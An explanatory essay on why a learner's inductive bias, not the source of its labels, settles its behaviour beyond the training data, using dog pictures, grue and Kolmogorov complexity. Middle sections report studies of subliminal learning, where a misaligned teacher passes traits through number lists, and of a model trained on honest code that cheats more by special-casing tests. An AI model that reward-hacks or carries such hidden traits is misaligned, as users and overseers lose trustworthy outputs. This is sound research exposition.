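# How a learner's prior, rather than the source of its labels, decides behaviour beyond the training data

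## Labels, training inputs and the cases beyond them

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, people give a program examples with the correct answers, and the program produces a rule for answering new cases. For example, users of a spam filter mark some e-mails as spam, and the filter uses those marks to produce a rule for sorting new mail. Researchers call the examples "inputs", the answers "labels" and the program a "learner".

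Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain the set-up with papayas in their standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning*. Someone tastes some papayas and records the colour and softness of each, and whether it was tasty. In symbols, the learner receives a finite sequence S = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)), where each x comes from a set X of possible inputs and each y from a set Y of possible labels. It must return a function h from X to Y, which labels every possible papaya. Training therefore means using the m labelled examples to choose one function from a great many.

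The labels in the examples come from a *labelling procedure*, which is anything that assigns a label to every input, including inputs it was never given. It could be a taster, a program, a committee or another model. The taster, for example, would have had a verdict on papayas she never tried. The learner receives only a table with m rows, each holding one of the *training inputs* and its label, with no record of how the labels were produced. Two procedures that assign the same labels to those m inputs therefore produce the same table, however much they differ on other inputs.

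### Dogs in the snow

Suppose a person who knows dogs labels each photograph in a set "labrador" or "other". Every labrador in the set stands in snow, and every other dog stands somewhere without snow. A short program checks only for snow, printing "labrador" if it finds any and "other" if it doesn't. The program and the person give the same label to every photograph in the set, but the program would label a labrador on a beach "other". The person's procedure is the *intended procedure*, the one the designers want the model to follow on all inputs, but nothing in the labelled photographs identifies it as the intended one.

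Lynch and colleagues' *Spawrious* (2023) is a set of photorealistic dog pictures made by an image generator. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists four breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador, corgi) and six backgrounds (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach, mountain), which makes 24 combinations. In one part of the original training data, 97% of the bulldogs appear in jungle and 3% on a beach; in another part the split is 87% to 13%. A rule that identifies bulldogs by the jungle gets the beach bulldogs wrong, so the labels contain some evidence against it, although a learner might keep the rule despite a 3% error or memorise the exceptions. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) uses a version without the exceptions, in which each breed always appears with its own background. This version is an *ambiguous training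 set*, meaning one whose labels fit two or more procedures that give different answers on other inputs.

If each picture in such a set is reduced to its breed and background, with labradors shown in snow and the labels kept as "labrador" and "other", the training inputs cover four of the 24 combinations of four breeds and six backgrounds. The breed rule and the snow rule still agree on 12 of the remaining 20, which contain neither a labrador nor snow. They disagree on the other eight, which are labradors against the five other backgrounds and the three other breeds in snow. To find out which rule a trained model follows, researchers have to test it on some of those eight. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which uses a harder variant of the data, describes one way to make such pictures. The researchers keep the dog's original pixels, position, scale and pose, and place it in an environment chosen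 without regard to breed.

When breed and background disagree, which one a model follows can depend on the model. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) used Spawrious with one background per breed in training (labradors had snow) and different pairings at test time. They used existing vision networks that other groups had trained on large collections of unlabelled images. The results reflected the breed with DINO-v2 and the background with MoCo-v3. The labels were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Both networks were the same basic type and size, so the difference probably lies in their earlier training, though this single comparison does not isolate which part of that training was responsible.

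### Why more photographs do not help

A labrador on a beach is *off-distribution* here, meaning that the process supplying the training inputs rarely or never produces inputs of that kind. The same is true of an icy road for someone who learned to drive in a dry city over one summer. How she brakes the first time she drives on ice is her *extrapolation*; for a trained model, the word means its outputs on off-distribution inputs. Her lessons were consistent with both "brake firmly" and "brake firmly unless there is ice", so she had no chance to find out which rule she had learned.

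An input can be new without being off-distribution. A new image of a labrador in snow, even from an odd angle, is still the kind of input the source regularly produces. Ordinary tests use inputs like this because the test set is usually a held-back part of the original data, so the snow rule would get a perfect score.

Learning theory has the same limit. In a summer-school lecture, Ben David (2024) stated the field's simplest guarantee. The learner chooses from a finite class H of functions that contains the true labelling rule, and the inputs are drawn independently from a probability distribution D. If the number of examples is greater than log(|H|/δ)/ε, then with probability above 1 − δ, any function in H that best fits the examples has an error below ε. For the dogs, H can be all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways to label the 24 combinations "labrador" or "other". With ε and δ both at 0.01,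 a little over 2,100 photographs are enough.

The theorem's guarantee is useful for labradors in snow but doesn't extend to labradors elsewhere, because "error" means the share of mistakes on fresh inputs from D, and here D never produces a labrador outside the snow. The breed rule and the snow rule both have zero error, so the theorem holds whichever one the learner picks, even after two billion photographs. More data can help when the source produces cases that distinguish the two rules, even if they are rare. At the 3% rate in the original Spawrious data, a thousand bulldog pictures include about thirty on a beach, and a larger collection includes more. If the rate is zero, collecting more pictures from the same source never adds such a case, so somebody has to change the source, for instance by photographing labradors in summer.

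In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, the psychologist Griffiths generated ten noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted them with a straight line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial. The eighth-degree curve passed very close to every point, but its predictions varied widely over a hundred repetitions with fresh points. With a hundred points, the quadratic and the eighth-degree polynomial were about equally stable. More data can therefore make the choice of function family nearly irrelevant, but this result concerns only new values within the fixed range from which Griffiths drew his points. Outside that range, the x⁸ term soon dominates, and a difference in its coefficient too small to notice among the data produces a huge difference in the prediction.

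### Inductive bias and prior

When more than one function fits the labels, the choice between them depends on the learner. Everything in the learner that favours one fitting function over another is called its *inductive bias*. In a neural network, this includes the architecture (how its units connect), the initial weights (the numbers it starts from), the optimiser (the method that adjusts those numbers), regularisation (penalties and other devices that discourage some solutions) and any earlier training.

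People have such biases too. A man who falls ill after eating oysters at a dinner with loud music blames the oysters, although he has exactly as much evidence against the music, which was there every time the oysters were. *Understanding Machine Learning* describes the same disposition in rats, which learn to avoid a food whose taste or smell came before nausea. They did not learn to avoid a food that was followed by an electric shock, even after repeated trials, or to connect a sound with nausea. The textbook compares them with B. F. Skinner's pigeons. The rats did better because they did not treat every coincidence as a possible cause, whereas the pigeons, which received food at regular intervals whatever they did, came to repeat the pecking or head-turning that happened to come before it.

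"Bias" here means inductive bias, a neutral term for a property of the learner that doesn't depend on the true function. For example, a program that can only draw straight lines will fit a straight line to any data. Statistical bias, as Griffiths points out, is the gap between a learner's average prediction and the true function, so it changes when that function changes.

A *prior* is a probability distribution over functions before the learner has seen any labels, and it is often a convenient way to describe an inductive bias. The standard example, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* also uses, is tomorrow's sunrise. "The sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day up to and including today" both fit every morning on record, but nearly everyone puts almost all the probability on the first, and did so before checking any mornings. A neural network contains no such list of probabilities,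 so its prior is a description of what its training tends to produce.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman gave this sort of case its classic form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing *grue* if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* imagines a gemologist whose notebook, at time *t*, records only green emeralds. Those emeralds are also all grue, so the notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that the next stone will be green and the second that it will be blue. The date of examination plays the same role here as the snow. In a later note quoted by Chow, Goodman rejects a common reading on which emeralds would change colour at *t*. In a world of grue emeralds, people simply happen to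 come across the green ones first.

Which hypothesis looks simple depends on the language one starts from. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, and Rudolf Carnap proposed to keep such words out of induction. But "green" also needs a time in its definition if one's basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where *bleen* means blue if examined before *t* and otherwise green. Green then means grue if examined before *t* and otherwise bleen. This dependence on language will come up again with description length, the number of bits it takes to write a function down.

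Goodman's own answer was that when two hypotheses fit the data equally well, we should choose the one whose words are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more in past predictions. "Green" has a long history of such use, and "grue" has almost none. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this answer also fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an annotated bibliography on the riddle had more than 300 entries by 1994.

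Studying trained models does not require settling that dispute. Goodman wanted to know which predictions are legitimate, whereas someone with a trained model wants to know which predictions it will make, and experiments can partly answer that. In both cases, the observations in the notebook do not support green over the alternatives, so anyone who predicts green is relying on something else as well. On Goodman's account this is a history of earlier use, which is similar to what a network gets from earlier training.

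### A learner with no bias at all

Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that a learner cannot generalise without a bias. By bias he meant any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from its fit with the training examples. A learner without a bias goes strictly by the examples, so it has to keep every function that fits them.

In the dog example, training fixes the label for four combinations and leaves the other 20 open, so 2²⁰ functions, or 1,048,576, fit the training data. Exactly half of them label the labrador on the beach "labrador" and half label it "other", because each function can be paired with one that differs from it only on that combination. The same tie occurs for every combination outside the training set. More examples reduce the number of functions but don't break the tie. After 23 of the 24 combinations, two functions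 are left, and they give the last one different labels. An unbiased learner can repeat the labels it has seen but has no basis for labelling anything else. The no-free-lunch theorems later generalised this point.

So any learner that gives an answer for the beach labrador has a bias, but Mitchell's argument doesn't establish which way the bias will go, or whether the source of the labels matters. If the dog expert and the snow program produce the same table, can the trained model depend on which of them produced it? Checking for snow is presumably a simpler procedure than recognising a labrador, but does a learner tend to favour the simpler procedure, and by what measure of simplicity? People who label statements as true or false usually want a model that answers truthfully, but a model that predicts what the labeller would say, mistakes included, fits those labels at least as well. Can a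 model that receives only the labels learn the intent behind them?

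## Why identical labels leave the choice to the learner

If the dog expert and the snow program produce the same table, the trained model cannot depend on which of them produced it. To see why, treat a training run as a function A with four arguments:

h = A(x, y, L, r)

Here x is the list of training inputs, y the list of their labels, L the learner, r a random seed, and h the trained model. The seed is a number that fixes every chance event in the run, such as the choice of starting weights and the order of the examples. Some chips also round slightly differently from run to run, and r can include that.

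If two labelling procedures, P and Q, satisfy P(xᵢ) = Q(xᵢ) for every training input xᵢ, the list y is the same under both, so A has the same four arguments and returns the same h. Engineers often choose the seed at random and get a slightly different model each time, but the distribution of seeds doesn't depend on who did the labelling, so any given model is as likely under P as under Q. If 700 of 1,000 runs on the expert's labels give a model that follows the snow, about 700 of 1,000 runs on the program's labels will too.

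The same argument would hold for any method of turning a table into a rule, not just neural networks. It doesn't predict what the model does with a labrador on a beach. The model might follow P, Q, or some third rule, but whichever it follows, the source of the labels can't be the reason.

### An example with sixteen numbers

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0 to 15, written as four binary digits, so that 5 is 0101 and 8 is 1000. The training data covers 0 to 7. Procedure P labels a number "yes" if it is odd, and procedure Q labels it "yes" if it is odd or at least 8. Both label the training inputs no, yes, no, yes, no, yes, no, yes. From 8 upwards, Q always gives "yes" while P still gives "no" for even numbers, so they differ on 8, 10, 12 and 14. The training data leaves eight of the sixteen labels open, so 2⁸ = 256 labellings fit it, including those produced by P and Q.

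Logistic regression, one of the simplest learners, gives each number a score by multiplying its digits by weights and adding a constant:

z = w₈b₈ + w₄b₄ + w₂b₂ + w₁b₁ + c

The b's are the digits, each 0 or 1, and each w is named after the value of its digit. The model converts the score to a probability of "yes" with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a positive score means "yes". Training moves each weight in the opposite direction to its gradient, the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows. With the usual error measure, the gradient for weight wⱼ on one example is (σ(z) − y)·bⱼ, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The digit b₈ is 0 in every number from 0 to 7, so the gradient for w₈ is zero at every step and w₈ keeps its initial value.

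The leftover weight, w₈, controls behaviour beyond the training data. The number 8 + k has the same last three binary digits as k, so its score is the score of k plus w₈. Suppose training stops when every even number from 0 to 6 scores −3 and every odd number from 1 to 7 scores +3.

| Starting value of w₈ | Score of 8 | Score of 9 | Rule the model follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | −2 | odd and below 8 |
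| 0 | −3 | 3 | odd (P) |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | odd, or at least 8 (Q) |

A model that starts with w₈ at 0 gives 8 a 5% chance of being a "yes", and one that starts with w₈ at 5 gives it an 88% chance. Nobody proposed the rule in the top row, but it also fits the labels. The other 253 labellings fit too, but with these scores no value of w₈ produces any of them.

Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. No gradient pushes w₈ back up, so at 0.1% a step, a w₈ that starts at 5 falls to about 0.03 after 5,000 steps, and the model follows P. Training length also matters. Without weight decay, the scores of the even numbers keep falling throughout training. Once they drop below −5, the model that started with w₈ at 5 also answers "no" for 8.

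A schoolteacher who means "odd" and a program that computes Q give the same labels, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so the gradients are the same whichever of them does the labelling. A learner with w₈ at 5 learns Q from the schoolteacher's labels, and a learner with w₈ at 0 learns P from the program's.

### The same argument as Bayesian odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function f after seeing the training set S as the prior probability of f, times the likelihood of S under f, divided by the overall probability of S. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, apply it to networks that fit their training labels perfectly. The likelihood is then 1 for a function that gives every training label and 0 for any other. For two functions that both fit, it cancels:

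Pr(P | S) / Pr(Q | S) = Pr(P) / Pr(Q)

If a learner's prior gives P a probability of one in a thousand and Q one in fifty thousand, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of P both before and after training. The labels rule out every function that doesn't fit them, which raises the probabilities of all the remaining functions, including P and Q, by the same factor.

Random mistakes in the labels don't change this. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the likelihood of the eight labels is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, under both P and Q, because the likelihood depends only on a function's outputs on the training inputs. In a Bayesian logistic regression with independent priors on the weights, w₈ doesn't appear in the likelihood, so its distribution after training is the same as its prior.

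For a neural network, Mingard and colleagues define the prior of a function f as the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f. They cite evidence that ordinary training picks among the functions that fit the data in roughly the proportions Bayes' rule gives, so the prior odds are a fair first approximation to how a network chooses. In one experiment, they trained networks on half of the 128 strings of seven binary digits. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training labels, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the other half. Networks did much better when the target function was simple, but how much better depended on the spread of the initial weights, even though every network fitted all 64 labels.

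### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 makes a broader claim. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, summarise it, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen inputs, 50%, if one averages over all possible yes-or-no problems. (They credit Schaffer, in 1994, with the result as well.)

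We can check this by counting in the sixteen-number example. Whatever a learner answers for 8 to 15, one of the 256 labellings matches all eight answers, eight match seven, 28 match six, 56 match five and 70 match four. The counts then fall symmetrically to the one labelling that matches none. Averaged over all 256 labellings, the learner gets four out of eight right, whether it follows P, follows Q or tosses coins.

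The choice of learner can still matter, and a general-purpose learner can still be good, because the average gives all 256 labellings equal weight and real problems need not be spread so evenly. Goldblum and colleagues argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that data have no structure. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself, so a data set drawn uniformly would almost never compress. Real data sets do compress. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections and several tables of data, and most of the labels shrank well below the size that random labels would need. A learner that favours compressible functions can therefore beat 50% on real problems, even though it must do worse than 50% on others that rarely occur.

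That is a good reason to expect learning to work, but it helps less with P and Q, since both have short descriptions. The theorem doesn't help with them either, because it concerns average accuracy, and a learner that follows P has the same average as one that follows Q, even though they give opposite answers for 8. The argument from identical labels applies to a single pair of procedures, without an average or any assumption about which problems are common.

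### Where the premises fail

The argument holds only if P and Q agree on every training input, the training inputs are the same under both, and the procedure can affect the run only through the labels. Real training often fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

Exact agreement is the easiest condition to break. If the schoolteacher labels 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 7, her "no" for 8 differs from Q's "yes", and w₈ gets a gradient. How much a few such labels change the trained model again depends on the learner.

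The inputs are no longer the same when the labeller helps choose them. An expert who brings her own photographs will probably include some labradors on the beach, and one who skips pictures she finds doubtful leaves a pattern of gaps. This kind of selection can convey a preference even when every label already existed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that scores existing data by how well they agree with a model under a biasing instruction, and keeps the best matches.

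Long and Paulo (2026), in a preliminary research note titled *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, did without the biased model. They took 19,990 prompts that ask for the continuation of a list of numbers and filled the replies with uniformly random numbers. For each number, they estimated how much training on it would make a model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but left selected numbers out of the error calculation, which changed the animal it named. Because the numbers were random, they carried no preference for any animal, so the effect came entirely from the choice of which numbers to include in that calculation. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between those trained with the same recipe from different random seeds.

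The remaining premise fails when a label contains more than the answer people have in mind. A network that trains another often supplies soft labels, which give a probability for every possible answer. Two such networks can both give "labrador" 90%, but their labels differ if one gives most of the remainder to "corgi" and the other to "bulldog". With language models, the label is usually a long text, and two labelling procedures give identical labels only if they produce exactly the same text. A person who checks only whether the final answer is right ignores most of the text the learner is trained on. The order of the training examples can also carry information if the labeller chooses it.

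### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) describes the best-known example of such a leak. The researchers gave a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a fondness for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They trained a "student" model on those lists alone and then asked it for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*. The same thing happened with other animals and with trees. Students also picked up worse traits. After training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, some encouraged crime and violence, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student derived from the same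 model.

The owl teacher and the plain model give their students different labels, because the labels are the numbers themselves and the numbers differ, even though both teachers' lists are good answers to "continue this sequence". The student's behaviour therefore isn't a counterexample, although it depends on which of them wrote the list. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that teachers with different favourites would continue a list in the same way at most points. Their predictions differ at a few places, which the researchers call "divergence tokens", and most of the transfer disappears if training ignores those places. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) examined 7,288 lists from an owl-loving teacher and found that the five tokens contributing most in each list accounted, on average, for 67% of the gap in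 likelihood between owl-loving and neutral instructions. If the owl teacher and the plain model had produced the same numbers throughout, their students would have been the same too.

It is less obvious why a slight change in the numbers should bring back owls in particular. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the co-author Owain Evans explained that similar effects occur in tiny networks, where the mechanism is easier to follow. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated one such experiment with 100 seeds. Their network has thirteen outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of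 random noise. Although it never sees a digit or a digit's label during training, it then recognises handwritten digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

A simplified case with a single training step explains the result. Let both networks start at weights θ₀, and let the teacher take one step d that reduces its error on digits. The teacher's spare outputs then move by about Jd, where J is the matrix of rates at which each spare output changes with each weight. The student, still at θ₀, tries to close that gap. If it minimises the squared difference, its own step is proportional to JᵀJd. The dot product of the two steps is then proportional to

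d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's step. Since d points in the direction that reduces the digit error fastest, a small student step cannot increase that error, and it reduces it unless Jd is zero. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a more detailed result of this form and call shared starting weights a strict prerequisite. A student that starts elsewhere has a different matrix in place of J, and the product can then take either sign.

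The guarantee doesn't cover real training, which takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora found that the alignment was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, so the two directions were almost at right angles. When they removed the aligned part from each of the student's steps, its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but it still matched the teacher's spare outputs, which were its training labels, about as well as before.

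In language models, too, the link between owls and numbers seems to be an accident of one set of weights. A meaningful link would be, for example, a cat-lover writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reasoned that random noise in the weights would weaken a meaningful link and strengthen an accidental one. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they tested such vectors from one model, OLMo, on numbers written by another, Qwen, the vectors made OLMo's predictions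 of those numbers worse. So a student built on a different model can receive the same lists without learning anything about owls.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and learning a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" determines how flexible it is. Before training, their Qwen model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, it did so 9.1% of the time at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction that the model had seen in training. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal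 learning only with low-rank training.

Neither result settles the matter for the original GPT-4.1 experiments, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, and the tiny networks show the effect when all their weights are trained. On Llama 3.1, Nief and colleagues saw no transfer, whereas Hadley and Gultepe, who tuned the training settings for each model, saw students name the teacher's animal almost every time. If the effect is as fragile as Nief and colleagues believe, it is a smaller practical worry. It also illustrates the learner's influence, since with data from the same kind of teacher, the rank alone could determine whether the student preferred wolves.

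### Perfect labels and a model that cheats more

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, report a leak that is visible to anyone who reads the text. They used coding problems that each have one wrong test case, which a correct program fails. A model can pass that test only by special-casing, which means writing the wrong answer for that one input into the program. This is a form of *reward hacking*, getting a good score without doing the task properly.

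They instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it special-cased them in 28% of its responses. They then sampled ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones, used another model to filter out remaining cheats, and removed by hand two or three that it had missed. This left 146 honest solutions. When they trained GPT-4o-mini on these with the instruction still in place, it cheated less than before. When they deleted the instruction from the training examples, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind.

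By the judge's standard, every label was perfect. An honest programmer who never thought of cheating would have received the same 146 labels if each response were marked only "honest" or "cheat". But the training used the whole response, including the reasoning before the code. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one passage, the model considers a workaround for the incorrect results and then writes the correct program anyway. An honest programmer's reasoning would read differently, so the training text would differ despite the identical labels. Deleting the instruction also changed the inputs, so the model learned to produce this kind of reasoning in reply to an ordinary request.

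Some of the effect could still be subliminal, since GPT-4o-mini was training on its own output. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same responses. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a great deal, cheated less. But in every case, the model trained without the instruction cheated more than the one trained with it. Because the effect also appears in other base models, it is hard to attribute to quirks of one set of weights, and the readable reasoning is the more likely cause. The evidence covers only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

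Several readers of the post suggested training on the code alone, without the reasoning, and one expected most of the effect to vanish. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. Its result is hard to predict if the honest programs differ in small ways, such as variable names or layout, from those a model would have written without the instruction. If the two sets of programs were identical character for character, the two trained models would have to be identical as well.

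## When the simpler procedure wins

A learner that prefers simple rules will pick up "odd" rather than "odd, or at least 8", whether the labels came from a schoolteacher who labels the odd numbers "yes" or from the program that computes Q. One could object that rules like Q are contrived and that any sensible learner will choose "odd" because it is simpler. That prediction is often correct, but it is a claim about the learner rather than the source of the labels.

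### Counting the bits in a rule

To say how strong such a preference is, we need a measure of simplicity. The standard one is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. The complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a string of 10,000 ones has a low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first 10,000 binary digits of π also have a low complexity, although they look random. A string recording 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. The complexity of a labelling procedure is the length of the shortest program that takes any input and returns its label.

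No program can calculate K for every string. Writing a 46-bit program for Q proves that K(Q) is at most 46, but no general method can rule out a shorter program. The bit counts for rules below are therefore invented for illustration.

Solomonoff used this measure to define a prior, which gives a rule f the weight

w(f) = 2^(−K(f))

To see where this comes from, suppose we write programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 40-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so a given short program comes up far more often than a given long one. (No valid program may be the beginning of another, or the probabilities could add up to more than 1.) Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, describes the prior as combining Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, with a principle of Epicurus, which keeps every explanation that fits, so that every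 computable rule gets some weight and the short ones get the most.

If P and Q both fit the training set S, the likelihoods cancel as before, and the odds are

Pr(P | S) / Pr(Q | S) = 2^(K(Q) − K(P))

Suppose P takes 40 bits and Q takes 46. The six-bit difference gives odds of 64 to 1 in favour of P. Each further bit doubles the odds, so a 20-bit difference gives about a million to one. Even a slightly longer procedure is therefore much less likely, which is why the reply is so often right about the outcome.

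These odds are the same whoever did the labelling. If we count only P and Q, the learner gives P a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5%, so it will very likely label 8 as P does. That label is right if the schoolteacher supplied the training labels and wrong if the program that computes Q did. The simple rule wins because it matches the learner's bias, which would probably also favour the snow rule in the dog example.

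### A guarantee that needs corrections

Solomonoff's prior comes with a strong guarantee, and it might seem to rescue the learner even when Q was the source. Suppose the learner predicts labels one at a time and hears the correct label after each prediction. Let pₜ be the probability it gave to the correct label at step t. If Q is the true rule, the product of all these probabilities can never fall below Q's prior weight, 2^(−K(Q)), because Q predicted every label correctly. Taking logarithms gives

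Σ −ln pₜ ≤ K(Q) · ln 2

Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the probabilities that the learner gave to wrong labels also add up to at most K(Q) · ln 2. For a 46-bit rule this is about 32, so a learner that drew each guess at random from its predicted probabilities would make at most 32 mistakes on average, even over an endless sequence. Hutter proves a version of this result for probabilistic sources.

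The bound covers only the predictions the learner makes in the sequence, each followed by a correction. If 8 appears, the learner may get it wrong, but the correction immediately rules out P. If the sequence cycles through 0 to 7 forever, the learner soon makes almost no mistakes, and the odds between P and Q stay at 64 to 1.

A preference for short rules can still be a good policy. Grünwald and Vitányi describe it as a strategy for learning, not a belief that the true source is likely to be simple. They write that even when the source is complex, it is wise to prefer simple models while the sample is small, because complex models can easily fit random fluctuations. But this policy can still give the wrong answer for 8.

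### Short in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

for every string x. The proof is short. Take the shortest Java program that prints x, and put in front of it a Lisp program that translates Java into Lisp. The result is a Lisp program that prints x, and it is longer than the Java program only by the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither translator depends on x.

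*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to Lisp and Python, and notes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. The rules we are comparing, however, are short and differ in length by only six bits. Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size for such a constant. If C is 100, changing the language could lengthen one rule by 100 bits and shorten the other by 100, so a rule that is six bits shorter in one language could be up to 194 bits longer in another.

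A language that reverses the order is easy to build. Let the one-bit program "0" compute Q, and let "1" followed by any program of the old language do what that program did before. The new language can still express everything the old one could. Q now takes one bit and P takes 41, so the odds favour Q by 2⁴⁰ to 1, about a trillion to one. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of 45.

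Müller, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, uses the same trick on a string of a million random bits. The probability that a random program prints the string is about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine, but more than one half on the altered machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) makes the general point that a suitable language can give any fixed string any desired complexity. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a related 2015 result by Leike and Hutter that any way of acting in any environment can count as optimal on the right machine.

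The altered machine looks artificial, and Müller tried to define that mathematically. It can imitate the ordinary machine if the user adds a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs the million-bit string to imitate it. This suggests that natural machines might be those that others can easily imitate. Müller let all universal machines imitate one another at random and looked for long-run frequencies that could measure naturalness. No such frequencies exist, because the process can continue forever along a chain of ever stranger machines. The more general reason for the failure is that renaming the strings a machine prints gives a different machine, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one set of names. Müller therefore argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must fail too.

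Goodman's riddle about green and grue raised the same difficulty. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, for which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, for which the reverse is true. It also gives the usual defence, that all versions of Solomonoff's prior converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. This defence works when the data eventually include a case where the rules disagree. An ambiguous training set never includes such a case, so each version keeps its original odds between P and Q.

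For practical purposes, "odd" (P) is still simpler than "odd, or at least 8" (Q). In Python, the test for P is `n%2` and the test for Q is `n%2 or n>7`. The second contains the first, as it would in most languages that people use. But the theorem doesn't supply a language-free sense in which P is simpler, so anyone who predicts that a learner will choose the simpler rule has to say in which language it is simpler.

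Hutter's own remedy for short sequences is to measure the length of a rule given everything already known. The background knowledge goes on an extra tape that the program can read without adding to its length. With enough background, reasonable languages give more similar lengths, but the ranking of rules then depends on what is on the tape. A 46-bit rule that is already on the tape takes only the few bits needed to point to it.

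For a neural network, the architecture, starting weights and any earlier training together play the role of the language and the tape. Researchers have evidence that networks tend to learn functions that are simple by several measures, but the ranking can differ from Python's. For example, the logistic regression that started with w₈ at 5 learned Q.

### When the labels disagree slightly

So far both rules have fitted the labels perfectly. Often the simpler rule makes a few mistakes. For example, if 3% of the bulldogs are on a beach, a rule that identifies bulldogs by the jungle background gets those wrong. The learner then has to weigh simplicity against fit.

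The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, puts both on one scale. Imagine sending the labels to a colleague who already has the photographs. You could first send a rule and then send whatever corrections the rule needs. The principle is to choose the hypothesis H that makes the whole message shortest:

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of the rule, and L(D | H) is the length of the description of the data D once the colleague has the rule. As *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out, one must first design a code for the hypotheses, which again means choosing a language. If two rules fit equally well, L(D | H) is the same for both, so the shorter rule wins.

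When a rule gives probabilities, encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the rule gave that label. A label with probability one half takes one bit, and a label with probability near one takes almost no bits.

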